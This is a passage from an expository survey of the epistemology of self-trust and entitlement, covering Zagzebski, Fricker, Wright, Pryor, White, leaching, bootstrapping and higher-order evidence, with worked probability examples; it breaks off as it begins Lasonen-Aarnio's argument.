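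Zagzebski's own version begins with someone who trusts only her own powers. By using them, she learns that certain people are reliable, just as she learns other facts. She may therefore trust them, and if she cares about the truth and has no reason to distrust them, she ought to. So far she is still an egoist, since she is relying on evidence about particular people. But she doesn't trust *herself* on the basis of evidence, because she has to trust herself before she can collect any. She trusts her own conscientious effort to get things right. Zagzebski concludes that this person must extend the same trust to others who are as conscientious and well placed as she is. If she refuses, she prefers her own faculties just because they are hers, and so cares more about them than about the truth.

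### Fricker's rotten bridge

Fricker denies that self-trust commits anyone to trusting people in general. She thinks the argument for such a commitment could start either from a belief that one is reliable or from the mere fact that one relies on oneself.

Suppose the argument starts from the belief that I am reliable. If certain features explain why I am reliable, then other people with those features are probably reliable too. Fricker accepts this, but she doubts that all human beings share the relevant features. Ordinary faculties make people reliable about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in the room, but to be reliable about what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value, a person needs some training, or care, or to have been at the meeting. A shared education might give someone a reason to trust her old schoolmates on chemistry, but not a stranger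 at the bus stop. People also often trust others without comparing them with themselves. A patient can trust her doctor's diagnosis because she knows the doctor went to a good medical school, although she couldn't diagnose anything herself.

Fricker thinks we rely on our own faculties because we have no choice, but we usually do have a choice about relying on other people. If so, the mere fact that we rely on ourselves doesn't commit us to relying on others. Suppose a woman running from a predator crosses a ravine on a rotten-looking bridge because there is no other way over. She isn't inconsistent if she refuses to cross similar bridges later, when nothing is chasing her.

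She also questions the principle of treating similar cases alike. If several children steal from a school cupboard and the teacher punishes one, fairness requires her to punish the others. But somebody who accepts a chocolate on Monday and for no reason refuses one on Tuesday has done nothing wrong. The principle matters when someone has a claim to equal treatment. Fricker argues that even if other people have a claim to our respect, this can't be a reason to believe them, because it has no bearing on whether their beliefs are true. We can respect them by listening carefully and being willing to think again.

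The argument from self-trust to trust in others depends on why self-trust is reasonable. If people are entitled to use their faculties because they can't do without them, as Enoch and Schechter think, the entitlement doesn't automatically extend to other people's faculties. Zagzebski has a partial answer, because her epistemic egoist also assumes that her own faculties are reliable, which gives her some reason to think that similar faculties are reliable too. Fricker's point about training still applies, since a conscientious person who has never studied chemistry is a poor guide to it.

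Fricker and Zagzebski are also arguing about claims of different strengths. Fricker takes universalism to mean that, absent defeaters, another person's belief is enough to justify believing the same thing outright. In her 2014 paper, Zagzebski says only that another person's belief always provides some reason to believe the same thing, and that other considerations may easily defeat this reason. Her weaker claim is more plausible, but it may make little difference to what anyone ends up believing. Zagzebski thinks it still matters whether we approach other people as "innocent until proven guilty" or ask them to prove their innocence first.

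### When other people disagree

People who trust both themselves and others have a reason to doubt themselves when others disagree with them. Zagzebski says this is a problem *within* self-trust, because their trust in others came from their trust in themselves. In *Self-Trust*, Foley compares such disagreement to learning about mistakes that people in general make, which also gives each person a reason to wonder about their own thinking.

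Several philosophers have argued that self-trust entitles a person to keep her view even when she disagrees with an *epistemic peer*, someone who has the same evidence and whom she expects to be equally reliable. David Enoch points out that a person can't treat her own judgment as just one source among many, because she has to use it to assess all the sources. He concludes that she may take a peer's disagreement as evidence that the peer is less reliable than she thought. Ralph Wedgwood makes a similar case for trusting one's own moral intuitions over other people's.

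Karl Schafer illustrates the idea with two lists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each answer on the first list is 95 per cent likely to be right. Nothing is known about the second list except that it agrees with the first on 95 questions and differs on five. Schafer infers that the second list is less reliable than the first.

But if the lists make their mistakes independently, the second list looks better than the first. The first list probably contains about five errors, so a perfect second list would agree with it on about 95 questions, which is what we find. Two lists that were each 95 per cent reliable would agree on only about 90 (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). Judging other people by how far they agree with us can mislead us because it ignores our own mistakes.

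The argument for standing firm also has a more general problem. A person must use her own faculties even to decide whom else to trust, which shows that she may rely on them without evidence that they are reliable. But to discount her peer's view, she needs them to be *more* reliable than the peer's, and the fact that she must use them doesn't show that they are.

Robert Pasnau offers a different defence of standing firm. He accepts that the evidence may favour giving ground, but thinks self-trust is valuable in itself, so a person may sometimes give her own view extra weight. But she trusts her faculties in order to get the truth, and she defeats that purpose if she goes on trusting them despite evidence that they have failed. Suppose two equally experienced members of a hiring panel read the same applications, and one ranks last the candidate whom the other ranks first. At least one of them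 has probably misjudged the evidence, and neither can assume that it was the other. How far they should change their minds depends on the case, and if their rankings differed less, both might be reasonable.

### Trusting oneself as a person

Foley and Zagzebski describe self-trust mainly as reliance on one's faculties. On a rival account, self-trust is a relation to oneself as a person, much like trust in a friend. We rely on a friend to help because she cares about what we need, and we feel let down if she doesn't try. We can't expect our eyesight to care or try, but we can expect ourselves to read a whole report before voting on it, and we may reproach ourselves if we don't. The person, rather than her faculties, decides which questions to pursue and when to check an answer.

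This fits what Foley and Zagzebski say about reflection and conscientiousness, since both are things a person does. Defenders of the account also claim that it has practical advantages, because someone who cares about getting things right and holds herself to that will probably inquire better than someone who doesn't. But a person with a damaged memory can do all of this and still be wrong, so this kind of trust leaves open whether her faculties work.

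Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, combines the two ideas. She thinks self-trust includes both reliance on one's faculties and confidence in one's willpower. The poet Giacomo Leopardi is said to have asked his childhood tutors to tie him to his chair because he doubted his ability to sit still, though not his intelligence.

Tanesini adds a third element, feelings of certainty. A traveller with a plane to catch keeps opening her bag to check for her passport. She remembers seeing it there and thinks her memory is good, but she still feels anxious. Even if she forced herself to stop checking, she wouldn't fully trust herself. Tanesini argues that we need feelings of certainty because we can't always reason about when to stop reasoning. Someone who had to work out whether she had enough evidence would then have to work out whether she had enough evidence for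 that conclusion, and so on, until she felt that the matter was settled. These feelings are easy to manipulate. People tend to find a claim truer when it is easier to read, so even changing the size of the type can affect how true it seems.

### Healthy and unhealthy self-trust

Tanesini distinguishes a healthy form of self-trust from three unhealthy ones and traces each to a kind of self-esteem. Psychologists measure self-esteem directly, by asking people what they think of themselves, and indirectly, for instance by asking how much they like the first letter of their name.

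| Form | How the person behaves | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Is confident, admits her limits, and treats doubts as a reason to improve | Secure: high on both measures |
| Arrogant | Feels superior, dismisses criticism and is quick to anger | Defensive: high when asked, low on indirect measures |
| Timid | Expects to fail and is afraid that others will notice | Damaged: low when asked, high on indirect measures |
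| Servile | Gives in to criticism and defers to people she wants to please | Damaged, as in the timid |

She thinks the unhealthy forms tend to get worse. In the studies she cites, people with defensive self-esteem prefer to compare themselves with those who have achieved less. Before a difficult task they may not prepare at all, so that they can blame a failure on lack of effort. People with damaged self-esteem prefer to compare themselves with those they think are better, and they put their own successes down to luck. Both groups collect misleading evidence about their abilities. People with secure self-esteem are more likely to respond to criticism by trying harder. (Self-trust can also suffer because someone else deliberately undermines it, as in gaslighting.)

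The psychological claims are less certain than the table suggests. Tanesini acknowledges that the indirect measures of self-esteem agree poorly, so they may not all measure the same thing. She also notes that some people with damaged self-esteem respond well to encouragement, which doesn't fit her description of the timid as resigned to failure.

Even without the theory of self-esteem, these characters are a problem for Foley's standard. An arrogant man's opinions may survive his most severe self-criticism because even that is mild. A timid woman may reason well and still find fault with everything she thinks. Zagzebski suggests that other people can correct such biases, since outsiders often notice a prejudice that a whole community shares. But the arrogant man will dismiss what they tell him, and a servile person will accept it too easily.

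## The critics: whether unearned trust can support knowledge

A woman meets a friend with red eyes and tear-stained cheeks, and believes that he is upset. Smith, in *Full Blooded Entitlement*, uses a case like this to set out a sceptical argument:

1. She has never acquired any warrant for thinking that other people have minds.
2. If she has never acquired such warrant, she doesn't have it.
3. If she doesn't have it, she has no warrant for believing that her friend is upset.

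The sceptic concludes that her belief is unwarranted, and that she is at most warranted in believing a weaker claim, such as that either her friend is upset or nobody else has a mind.

Entitlement theorists reject line 2, because they think she has had this warrant all along without doing anything to acquire it. The sceptic sees this as dogmatism, because the woman admits that other people might have no minds, has no evidence that they do, and dismisses the possibility anyway. A detective should not rule out a suspect in this way. Smith calls this the too-good-to-be-true problem.

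Wright answers that nobody can inquire into anything without trusting something. But a sceptic can accept this and still deny that such trust leads to knowledge. If the woman merely trusts that there are other minds, it is hard to see how she could *know* that her friend is upset. Philosophers who are not sceptics also raise this objection, and some of them think we never needed such trust.

### Pryor's liberal view

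The American philosopher James Pryor thinks that experience can give a person warrant directly. If it looks to her as if she has hands, she has warrant for believing that she has hands, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. She does not first need warrant for believing in a material world. Pryor calls this view dogmatism, and philosophers also call it *liberal*, in contrast to Wright's *conservative* view. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright (2007) says that his own side accepts that perception depends on presuppositions and looks for a warrant for them, whereas Pryor denies that it depends on them.

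Suppose someone sees a wall that looks red. On both views, she loses her warrant for believing it is red if she learns a red lamp is shining on it. The views differ on the ordinary case, in which she has never thought about lamps. Pryor requires only that she have no reason to suspect one. A conservative requires that she have some warrant for thinking the lighting is normal, even if she did nothing to get it.

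A liberal can reject line 1 of the sceptic's argument, because seeing her friend's tears may itself give the woman warrant for believing in other minds. This reply goes back to the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who offered a famous proof of the external world. McBride (2017), in *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'*, gives its steps as "I have hands", "if I have hands, an external world exists" and "so an external world exists". Most people feel something is wrong with this argument. According to McBride, Martin Davies suggests on the liberal's behalf that the argument can provide warrant for its conclusion but cannot settle the question for anyone who starts by treating it as open. Such a person cannot regard her experience as a reason to believe that she has hands.

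The liberal view is attractive mainly because it makes warrant easy to have, even for small children. But Wright thinks it fails when someone has to defend a claim, as with the blue jay on the bird feeder. If a zoo visitor says that the animals in a pen are zebras, and her companion asks whether they might be cleverly disguised mules, she can't reply that she doesn't need a view about that.

Wright also points out that a child needs to do no more to have warranted beliefs on his view than on Pryor's. He requires warrant for the presuppositions of perception, but everybody has that warrant without having to earn it. So he and Pryor agree about who has warranted beliefs, but disagree about whether those beliefs depend on something for which we have no evidence, and whether they are weaker for it.

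Despite its name, phenomenal conservatism is a more general form of the liberal view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, it makes sense to assume that things are as they seem until one has reason to doubt it. Some philosophers think this explains all warrant, including warrant for moral beliefs. Critics object that it would make absurd beliefs warranted for anyone to whom they seem true. For example, if affirming the consequent seemed valid to someone, he would have some warrant for believing that it is. So the liberal has as much trouble excluding bad starting points as Wright had with wood spirits.

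### Leaching

Wright himself raised the worry that trust might weaken whatever rests on it. If we take a cornerstone for granted without evidence, this status might seep upwards into our ordinary beliefs "like rising damp". He called this *leaching*. Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, credit a sharper version to Sebastiano Moruzzi. It concerns a person who believes that she has a hand:

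1. She runs a significant risk of error in accepting that there is a material world, because she has no evidence for it.
2. If there is no material world, she has no hand. So if she runs a significant risk in accepting that there is a material world, she also runs one in accepting that she has a hand.
3. Nobody knows something if she runs a significant risk of error in accepting it.
4. So she doesn't know that she has a hand.

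In 2004 Wright rejected line 2, arguing that there may be a material world even if a person has no evidence for it. If there is one and her eyes are working, she can find out that she has a hand by looking, and then she knows it. But she does not know that she knows it, and can only be entitled to claim that she does.

Wright thinks our belief that our most basic rules of inference are valid also rests on entitlement. On this view, a student can come to know that √2 is not a fraction by following valid steps from things she knows, but her claim to know it rests only on entitlement. This is a large concession if she wants to find out whether her reasoning has given her knowledge.

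Probability makes it harder to limit the problem to claims about knowledge. A proposition can't be more probable than anything it entails, because whenever the proposition is true, what it entails is true too. If someone gives the existence of a material world a probability of 0.8, she can't consistently give a higher probability to any claim that entails it, such as that she has a hand, that there is milk in the fridge or that the bus is late.

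More evidence will not help her unless it also makes a material world more probable. Smith shows this with the example of the tearful friend. Suppose that before they meet, the woman thinks it 0.8 likely that there are other minds. His red eyes rule out the possibility that his eyes are clear, but they don't count against the possibility that he has red eyes and no mind. If his appearance doesn't make other minds any more likely, she can be at most 0.8 confident that he is upset, however miserable he looks.

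Smith turns this into a dilemma for Wright, who says that we may trust cornerstones even though we lack the evidence to believe them. If it is likely that there are other minds, it is unclear why the woman shouldn't believe that there are. If it isn't likely, she shouldn't believe that her friend is upset either.

A similar problem arises for confidence. The woman ought to be at least as confident that there are other minds as she is that her friend is upset. Smith thinks that if she believes he is upset and is at least as confident that there are other minds, she counts as believing that there are other minds. So if entitlement permitted her only to trust that there are other minds, and not to believe it, she would be obliged to have a level of confidence that amounts to the belief she is forbidden to have.

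One could say instead that entitlement permits belief in cornerstones but can never give us knowledge of them. Smith objects that a person who accepted this theory could then reasonably believe "there are other minds, but I don't know that there are". Usually, learning that one doesn't know something is a reason to stop believing it. If someone says that bonobos are our closest living relatives and a primatologist replies that we don't know that, the first speaker should become less sure.

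Smith concludes that if there are entitlements at all, they must be *full-blooded*. A person who is entitled to a cornerstone may believe it, and if it is true she can know it, except in the unusual circumstances that prevent other warranted true beliefs from being knowledge. This stops the leaching, because the cornerstone is no longer weaker than the beliefs that depend on it. But it also means that the woman can know that there are other minds without having looked into it, which the sceptic found too good to be true. Smith admits that some will take this as a reason to reject entitlement altogether.

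His dilemma is a serious problem for Wright's distinction between trust and belief. Wright requires trust to exclude doubt, and it is hard to see how someone could exclude all doubt about a proposition while giving it a probability of only 0.8.

### Alchemy

Davies raised a further problem, in the opposite direction, in his half of the symposium with Wright. People often extend their knowledge by working out what follows from it. If a woman has evidence that she has a hand, and sees that this entails that there is a material world, she seems to have evidence for a material world too. Davies called this problem *alchemy* because the inference seems to turn mere trust into evidence, as alchemists hoped to turn lead into gold.

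The zoo example shows why this is suspicious. The animals' stripes are evidence that they are zebras, and if they are zebras, they are not mules disguised to look exactly like zebras. So the visitor seems to get evidence against the disguise just by looking at the animals, even though disguised mules would look the same.

Wright first answered both leaching and alchemy by denying that *evidence* for a claim is always evidence for whatever the claim entails. The visitor has evidence that the animals are zebras, but only an entitlement to accept that they are not disguised mules. She still has some kind of warrant for everything she knows to follow from her belief.

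Aidan McGlynn challenged this answer in *On Epistemic Alchemy*. As Wright reports it, his argument, which comes from John Hawthorne, runs roughly as follows:

1. The visitor's evidence that the animals are zebras is also evidence that *either* they are zebras *or* they are not disguised mules.
2. Since zebras are not disguised mules, this either-or claim is true in exactly the same circumstances as the claim that they are not disguised mules.
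3. So her evidence is evidence that they are not disguised mules.

It is hard to deny that evidence for one half of an either-or claim is evidence for the whole, and almost as hard to deny that evidence for a claim is evidence for any obviously equivalent claim. In 2014 Wright conceded a limited form of alchemy. He now says that the visitor gets evidence that the animals aren't disguised mules by looking, but that this evidence can't make her more confident than she was entitled to be beforehand.

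He compares her to someone who has just proved a theorem and then hears from a less able logician who has proved it too. She has more evidence than before, but the theorem is no more credible. This also lets Wright explain what is wrong with Moore's proof. The proof may add evidence for an external world, but it can't help anyone who lacked warrant for believing in one.

Wright also uses this concession against the leaching objection, since it means that cornerstones no longer lack evidence. Moretti (2017), in *Entitlement, epistemic risk and scepticism*, replies that this gets the order wrong. The woman is supposed to get her evidence for a material world from her evidence that she has a hand. But according to the leaching objection, she has no adequate warrant for believing that she has a hand if she only trusts that there is a material world. She has the evidence only if the objection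 fails, so she can't use it to answer the objection.

### White's probability argument

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, uses probability to argue that experience can't justify an ordinary belief unless the person already has independent warrant for rejecting sceptical alternatives. Let S be the proposition "there is no hand, but it seems there is". Suppose that, before looking, a woman gives S a probability of 0.05 and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she will seem to see a hand. She then looks and seems to see one.

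If S is true, she is certain to have this experience. So the new probability of S is its old probability divided by the probability of the experience:

P(S, given the experience) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10

Seeing what looks like a hand has doubled the probability of S, the hypothesis that she is being fooled. The experience ruled out half of the possibilities but not S, so S now makes up a larger share of what is left. Her confidence that S is false has dropped from 0.95 to 0.90, so the experience can't be what supports her denial of S.

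More generally, if a hypothesis has some chance of being true and guarantees an experience that was not already certain, having the experience makes the hypothesis more probable. White's argument also limits how confident the woman can be that she has a hand. After she looks, the probability that she has a hand is 0.90, lower than the 0.95 she gave to S being false before she looked. So she can be confident that she has a hand only if she was already more confident that S was false.

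The course handout *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) presents White's example of a gruesome experiment. While Jack is asleep, somebody draws one of three cards at random and follows its instructions:

- **Card A:** cut off his hands and replace them with fakes.
- **Card B:** leave his hands alone.
- **Card C:** cut off his hands and leave the stumps.

When Jack wakes up with his arms under the sheets, he should think it 2/3 likely that he does not have fake hands. He lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out card C and leaves A and B equally likely, so the probability that he does not have fake hands falls to 1/2. What Jack sees is evidence that he has real hands, but also that he has fake ones, since the probability of each rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

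This is awkward for Pryor, who thinks that an experience can give someone warrant for believing that she has a hand even if she had no prior warrant for denying S. She could then infer that S is false, because S can't be true if she has a hand. But the experience she bases this inference on has made S *more* likely. If she had no warrant for denying S before she looked, it is hard to see how looking could have given her any.

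One response on Pryor's behalf, in *Dogmatism without Mooreanism*, separates the claim that experience gives immediate warrant for "I have hands" from the claim that a person can use this warrant to show that her hands are not fake. A liberal who accepts only the first claim doesn't have to say that the experience supports the denial of S, but still hasn't explained why the woman was right to be 0.95 confident of that denial beforehand. Others question whether rational confidence must follow the ordinary rules of probability. Brian Weatherson, for example, distinguishes risks, which we can give definite probabilities, from uncertainties, which we can't, and sceptical possibilities may be uncertainties.

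A liberal might also accept all of White's numbers. They imply that a rational person must start out confident that S is false, but not that she must have earned this confidence. Pryor could say that it is reasonable to begin that way, but he would then be relying on a starting point that needs no evidence, which is very close to what entitlement theorists believe in. Smith counts White among the philosophers who have embraced a default warrant of this kind.

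### Bootstrapping

Suppose a driver wants to know whether her fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "half full" and believes that the tank is half full. She then reasons that the gauge reads "half full" and the tank is half full, so the gauge is right. After doing this on two hundred different days, she has recorded only correct readings, and she concludes that the gauge is extremely reliable. But she has never checked the tank, so her record would have been just as good if the gauge had been wrong every time.

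This is called *bootstrapping*, a problem that Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, credits to Richard Fumerton, Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen. The driver's argument has the same form as Alston's track-record argument for perception, but here it serves as an objection to any theory on which people can know things from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Burge and Pryor both think that perception is such a source.

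Defenders of entitlement can easily explain the driver's mistake. Reading a gauge is a derived method, so she needed evidence that the gauge worked before she relied on it. But they can't give this explanation for her eyes, memory or reasoning, because they think she may rely on these without such evidence.

Suppose a student does two hundred sums in her head. Each time, she believes her answer, notices that her reasoning led her to it, and concludes that her reasoning was correct. If she is entitled to rely on her reasoning for each sum, she seems to have warrant for each of these conclusions, and so for the further conclusion that she almost never makes mistakes. Yet she would have reached the same conclusion even if she were terrible at arithmetic.

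Altschul rejects both of the usual responses to bootstrapping. One is to require people to have warrant for believing that a faculty is reliable before they use it. This blocks bootstrapping, but it also implies that a small child who sees a red cube doesn't know that it is there. The other is to accept bootstrapping as a good way to reason, as James Van Cleve and Michael Bergmann do. Altschul thinks a responsible person who reasoned this way would notice that something had gone wrong.

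Altschul's own answer uses Burge's distinction between entitlement and justification. He imagines a man called Reggie, who sees an object in front of him and concludes that his experience of it is accurate. Reggie is entitled to his belief about the object, and Altschul assumes that he is also warranted in his belief about what he is experiencing. But Reggie *inferred* that the experience is accurate, so this belief needs justification, which requires him to be able to examine his reasons. If he examined them, he would see that he had taken the accuracy of his experience for granted. His warrant for the first two beliefs therefore doesn't carry over to the third.

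Entitled beliefs can still support other conclusions. If a woman sees that it is dark all around her, she may infer that the lights are off. This conclusion is about the lights, not her eyes, so she doesn't normally have to ask how good her eyesight is. Altschul does not offer a general principle for telling which inferences carry warrant.

Altschul wants to keep the principle that a person who has warrant for a belief also has warrant for what she knowingly deduces from it. So if Reggie has no warrant for thinking that his experience is accurate, he must also have lost his warrant for believing that the object is there. Sally, a four-year-old who sees the same thing and thinks no further about it, keeps hers. Altschul accepts this strange consequence of his answer. He suggests that Reggie may recover his warrant if he stops bootstrapping or asks Sally what she sees.

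But if Reggie notices that his argument is circular, he has a reason to stop using it, but no reason to think that his eyes are bad, so it is unclear why he should lose his warrant for believing what he sees. Altschul writes about perception and leaves other faculties open, and the remedy would also work less well for the student. The student could ask a classmate whether her answers are right, but she would need to reason about what the classmate told her.

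Probability explains more simply what is wrong with bootstrapping. The driver would get a perfect score whether or not the gauge was reliable, so the score is no evidence either way. If she was 0.7 confident in the gauge when she started, she should still be 0.7 confident after two hundred readings. This fits Wright's limit on alchemy, and it allows a student to rely on her reasoning without treating her score as a sign that she reasons well. A liberal still has to explain why the student can have warrant for each step but not for the conclusion.

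The student would do better to work through each sum again a week later and compare the answers. Careless slips would probably show up as differences, so if her answers match, she has some evidence that she isn't careless. But if she always thinks seven eights are fifty-four, her answers will match and still be wrong. Checking one's own reasoning can provide evidence only about the kinds of error the check could have revealed.

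### A Bayesian reply to leaching

Moretti uses White's argument against Wright, though it seemed to favour Wright by implying that we need warrant for rejecting S before we look. In the example with the hand, the woman ran a 0.05 risk of error when she dismissed S before looking. After looking, she runs a 0.10 risk of error in believing that she has a hand. So if Wright admits that dismissing sceptical possibilities is too risky for knowledge, he seems to have to say the same about believing that one has a hand, which is riskier.

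This is also why his 2004 reply is not enough. He said that the risk affects only our claims to know things, but the 0.10 is the risk that she has no hand. Moretti and Wright call this result *quasi-leaching*, because it shows only that the ordinary belief's risk is greater, not that the belief inherits this risk from the cornerstone. Their version uses a more elaborate sceptical hypothesis than S, in which there is no material world and a demon makes it seem to the woman that she has a hand, but the calculation works in the same way.

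They first ask whether the objection depends on measuring risk by probability. On Duncan Pritchard's account, a belief is risky if it would be false in a situation very like the actual one. If there is a material world, a world without one is very different from ours, so accepting that there is one is not risky. On Ebert, Smith and Durbach's account, risk depends on how normal it would be for things to go wrong. A lifetime of ordinary experiences without any material world would need an extraordinary explanation. Neither account supports the leaching objection, so it has to be about probability.

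Moretti and Wright then consider three replies. One is that the demon hypothesis is very improbable because there is no evidence for it. They reject this because it amounts to saying, as a liberal might, that we have overwhelming justification for denying the hypothesis. Wright's theory is meant to work even if the sceptic is right that we have no evidence for cornerstones.

A better reply is that we are entitled to treat cornerstones as certain. The woman would then give the demon hypothesis a probability of 0, and White's calculation couldn't raise it, because 0 divided by 0.5 is still 0. A critic will object that she lacks the evidence to be certain. Moretti and Wright answer that the risk she runs should depend on all her warrants, including those that need no evidence. They add that she is entitled to *treat* the cornerstone as certain, whether or not she can feel certain of it.

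The reply they find most promising is that we are entitled to *ignore* certain possibilities. The woman does not have to give the demon hypothesis any probability, not even 0. White's argument then doesn't apply, because it assumes that the hypothesis has a probability above 0. People already ignore some possibilities in this way. Someone who has just given a lecture on Descartes may worry that she has forgotten where she parked at the airport, but she won't worry that a demon has tampered with her memory.

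The philosopher David Lewis held that we can't properly ignore a possibility once we are paying attention to it. If that were right, the entitlement would disappear as soon as a sceptic suggested that a demon might be deceiving us. Moretti and Wright borrow an answer from Michael Williams, who points out that a person can ignore somebody at a party only if she knows that he is there. In the same way, we can be fully aware of a possibility and still refuse to take it into account.

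This reply can't remove S itself. Martin Smith pointed out that anyone who considers whether she has a hand, and whether she seems to have one, also has to consider S, the possibility that she seems to have one but doesn't. Moretti and Wright answer that once demons and similar scenarios are excluded, S covers only ordinary mistakes, which ordinary evidence can make very unlikely. If the woman gives S a probability of 0.001 before looking, she gives it 0.002 afterwards. White's argument still applies, but a risk that small need not stop her from knowing that she has a hand.

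### The objections that remain

*Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* traces leaching to a different source, the role of cornerstones in getting from evidence to ordinary beliefs. If that is right, leaching depends on a principle that, roughly, a conclusion can be no better supported than what the thinker relied on to reach it. The paper defends Wright on the grounds that some principles of this kind are false. But White's calculation doesn't depend on any such principle, so this defence doesn't answer it. McGlynn had already argued in *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* (2016) that the most stable version of Wright's view has no answer to leaching in its strongest form.

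The two replies that Moretti and Wright favour answer the calculation, but they change what an entitlement is. If we may treat it as certain that there is a material world, then Wright has come close to Smith's full-blooded entitlement, and the sceptic will again say that this is too good to be true. The right to ignore a possibility sounds more modest. However, Moretti and Wright explain what entitlements would have to be like to prevent leaching. They explicitly leave aside the case for thinking that we have any, so their paper gives a sceptic no new reason to think that we do.

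These replies also suit some presuppositions better than others. In standard Bayesian reasoning, if a person gives a proposition a probability of 1, no later evidence can lower it. That may be harmless for "there is a material world", but it would be a serious problem for "my memory is working", because people sometimes get good evidence that their memory is failing, and Wright agrees that such evidence can remove an entitlement.

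Trust in one's own reasoning also differs from trust in a material world. Someone who finds water on the kitchen floor may infer that the pipe has leaked. That conclusion doesn't entail that her reasoning is sound, since people can reason badly and be right by luck. So if she gives her reasoning a 0.8 chance of being sound, she can still be more than 0.8 confident about the pipe. If sound reasoning would always be right and unsound reasoning would be right half the time, she should be 0.9 confident (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5).

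White's argument, however, does apply to reasoning. It is possible that the pipe hasn't leaked but her reasoning will convince her that it has. When she becomes convinced, this possibility becomes more likely, so her conviction can't entitle her to dismiss it. She must already have had some warrant for dismissing it, from evidence or from entitlement.

Most of the time a person can ignore the possibility that her reasoning is faulty, and Moretti and Wright think people usually treat the everyday conditions their inquiries depend on in the same way. But they also note that people have degrees of confidence in these conditions when asked about them. If a doctor tells her that her new medicine often causes confusion, she can no longer ignore the possibility that her reasoning is faulty. She has to decide how probable it is, using the same reasoning that may be faulty.

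## When doubt about one's own mind removes the entitlement

The woman with the wet kitchen floor could rely on her reasoning without checking it first, until her doctor warned her that her new medicine often causes confusion. Under every theory of entitlement, such a warning can take this right away, but the theories are much less specific about how strong the warning has to be.

On Wright's conditions, a person may trust a presupposition as long as she has no sufficient reason to believe it untrue. Suppose the medicine confuses one patient in three. She probably isn't confused, so she has no sufficient reason to believe that she is, and she may go on trusting her reasoning. But Wright, in Wright and Davies, also suggests a stricter rule. If a person has a specific, prior reason to doubt a presupposition, what she finds out is no better warranted than that presupposition. A one-in-three chance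 of confusion is surely such a reason, so her conclusion about the leaking pipe is now only as good as her grounds for thinking that her head is clear. The stricter rule is more plausible, because nobody would want a surgeon to operate just because he is probably not confused.

Enoch and Schechter leave open whether a justified belief that a method is unreliable would be a defeater, but they distinguish a justification that other considerations outweigh from one that never existed. On their account, if the woman learns that she cannot explain anything by inference to the best explanation, she learns that she never met the success condition and so never had the justification. If the evidence about her mind is misleading, she still meets the condition, and the evidence can at most outweigh her justification.

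### Four grades of doubt

In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies imagines a solo pilot over Arizona who wonders whether she has enough fuel for a detour past the Grand Canyon. Suppose she has 23 gallons left and her plane flies 14 miles on a gallon, so she can go 322 miles. The canyon is 128 miles away and her destination is 167 miles beyond it, so the trip is 295 miles. She does the arithmetic correctly in her head and concludes that she has enough fuel.

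She might have any of four grounds for doubting this. Suppose that pilots with hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, do no better than chance on such questions and do not notice anything wrong.

| Grade of doubt | What the pilot knows | How often pilots in her position are right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Anyone's mind might be failing | No figure to go by |
| Known error rate | Healthy pilots get one such sum in fifty wrong | 98% |
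| Specific evidence about her now | Half of all pilots at her altitude have hypoxia | 74% |
| Proof of impairment | A reliable oxygen monitor shows that she has it | 50% |

The 74 per cent comes from averaging the two groups she might belong to: 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74.

The bare possibility of error cannot remove an entitlement, or nobody would have one. A known error rate should make the pilot a little less confident of her answer, but it gives her no reason to stop doing arithmetic. After the news about her altitude, however, she has about a one-in-four chance of being wrong about whether she will run out of fuel, so she needs a check before she can rely on her answer. If the monitor shows that she has hypoxia, the fact that she worked out the answer gives her no reason at all to believe it.

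Even then, she loses only part of her entitlement. Nothing in the example suggests that she can't read a gauge or hear the radio, so she can give the figures to ground control and ask someone there to do the sum.

### Putting one's own reasoning aside

The pilot's sum was correct. The hypoxia warning is evidence about how well she is reasoning, not about fuel or distances, and philosophers call this kind of evidence *higher-order evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses a similar pilot as its standard example and traces such cases to Adam Elga. Many epistemologists think the warning should change what the pilot believes about the fuel.

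Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, defends this view with an example. Experimenters give a man coffee and then a puzzle. If all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? He answers confidently and correctly that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell him that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while feeling normal. He happens to be immune. Christensen thinks he should still become much less confident, and asks whether it would be reasonable for him to bet heavily on his answer.

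If the man could go on using his reasoning at full strength, he could also use it to dismiss the warning:

1. The right answer is that Ferdinand is not a bull.
2. That is the answer I gave.
3. People whom the drug affects almost always give wrong answers.
4. So I am probably immune.

This is absurd, because the man has watched videos of drugged people insisting just as confidently on wrong answers. Yet the argument isn't circular in the usual ways, since none of its premises assumes that he is immune and the rules of logic are valid whatever he has drunk. Christensen concludes that the man must *bracket* his original reasons, at least to some extent, that is, set them aside when he judges how far to trust himself. Similarly, the pilot can't argue that she must be getting enough oxygen because 322 really is more than 295.

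Bracketing also separates this kind of defeat from ordinary undercutting. Suppose a juror saw footage in which Jocko appears to brag about a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin, the footage no longer shows which brother did it. If she learns instead that somebody slipped her a drug that distorts her judgement of explanations, the footage points to Jocko as strongly as ever, but she can't trust herself to judge how strongly.

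So what a person should believe can depend on who she is. Ground control can be sure that the fuel will suffice, but the pilot, who has the same figures, should not be. The evening before, she could have worked out that these figures meant enough fuel whether or not she was short of oxygen. But if hypoxia might also have affected her memory, she can't rely on that result in the air, even if she seems to remember it.

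Christensen admits that this has a drawback. The figures entail that she has enough fuel, so when she responds properly to the warning, she fails to believe something that follows from what she knows. He thinks even a perfect reasoner would do this if she received misleading evidence that she was not perfect. He also reports wide disagreement about the man with the coffee. Some people told him that the man should be at most 20 per cent confident, others that he should stay fully confident, and others something in between.

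### Can good reasoning keep its force?

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that the cost is too high. Applied to the pilot, the argument is roughly this:

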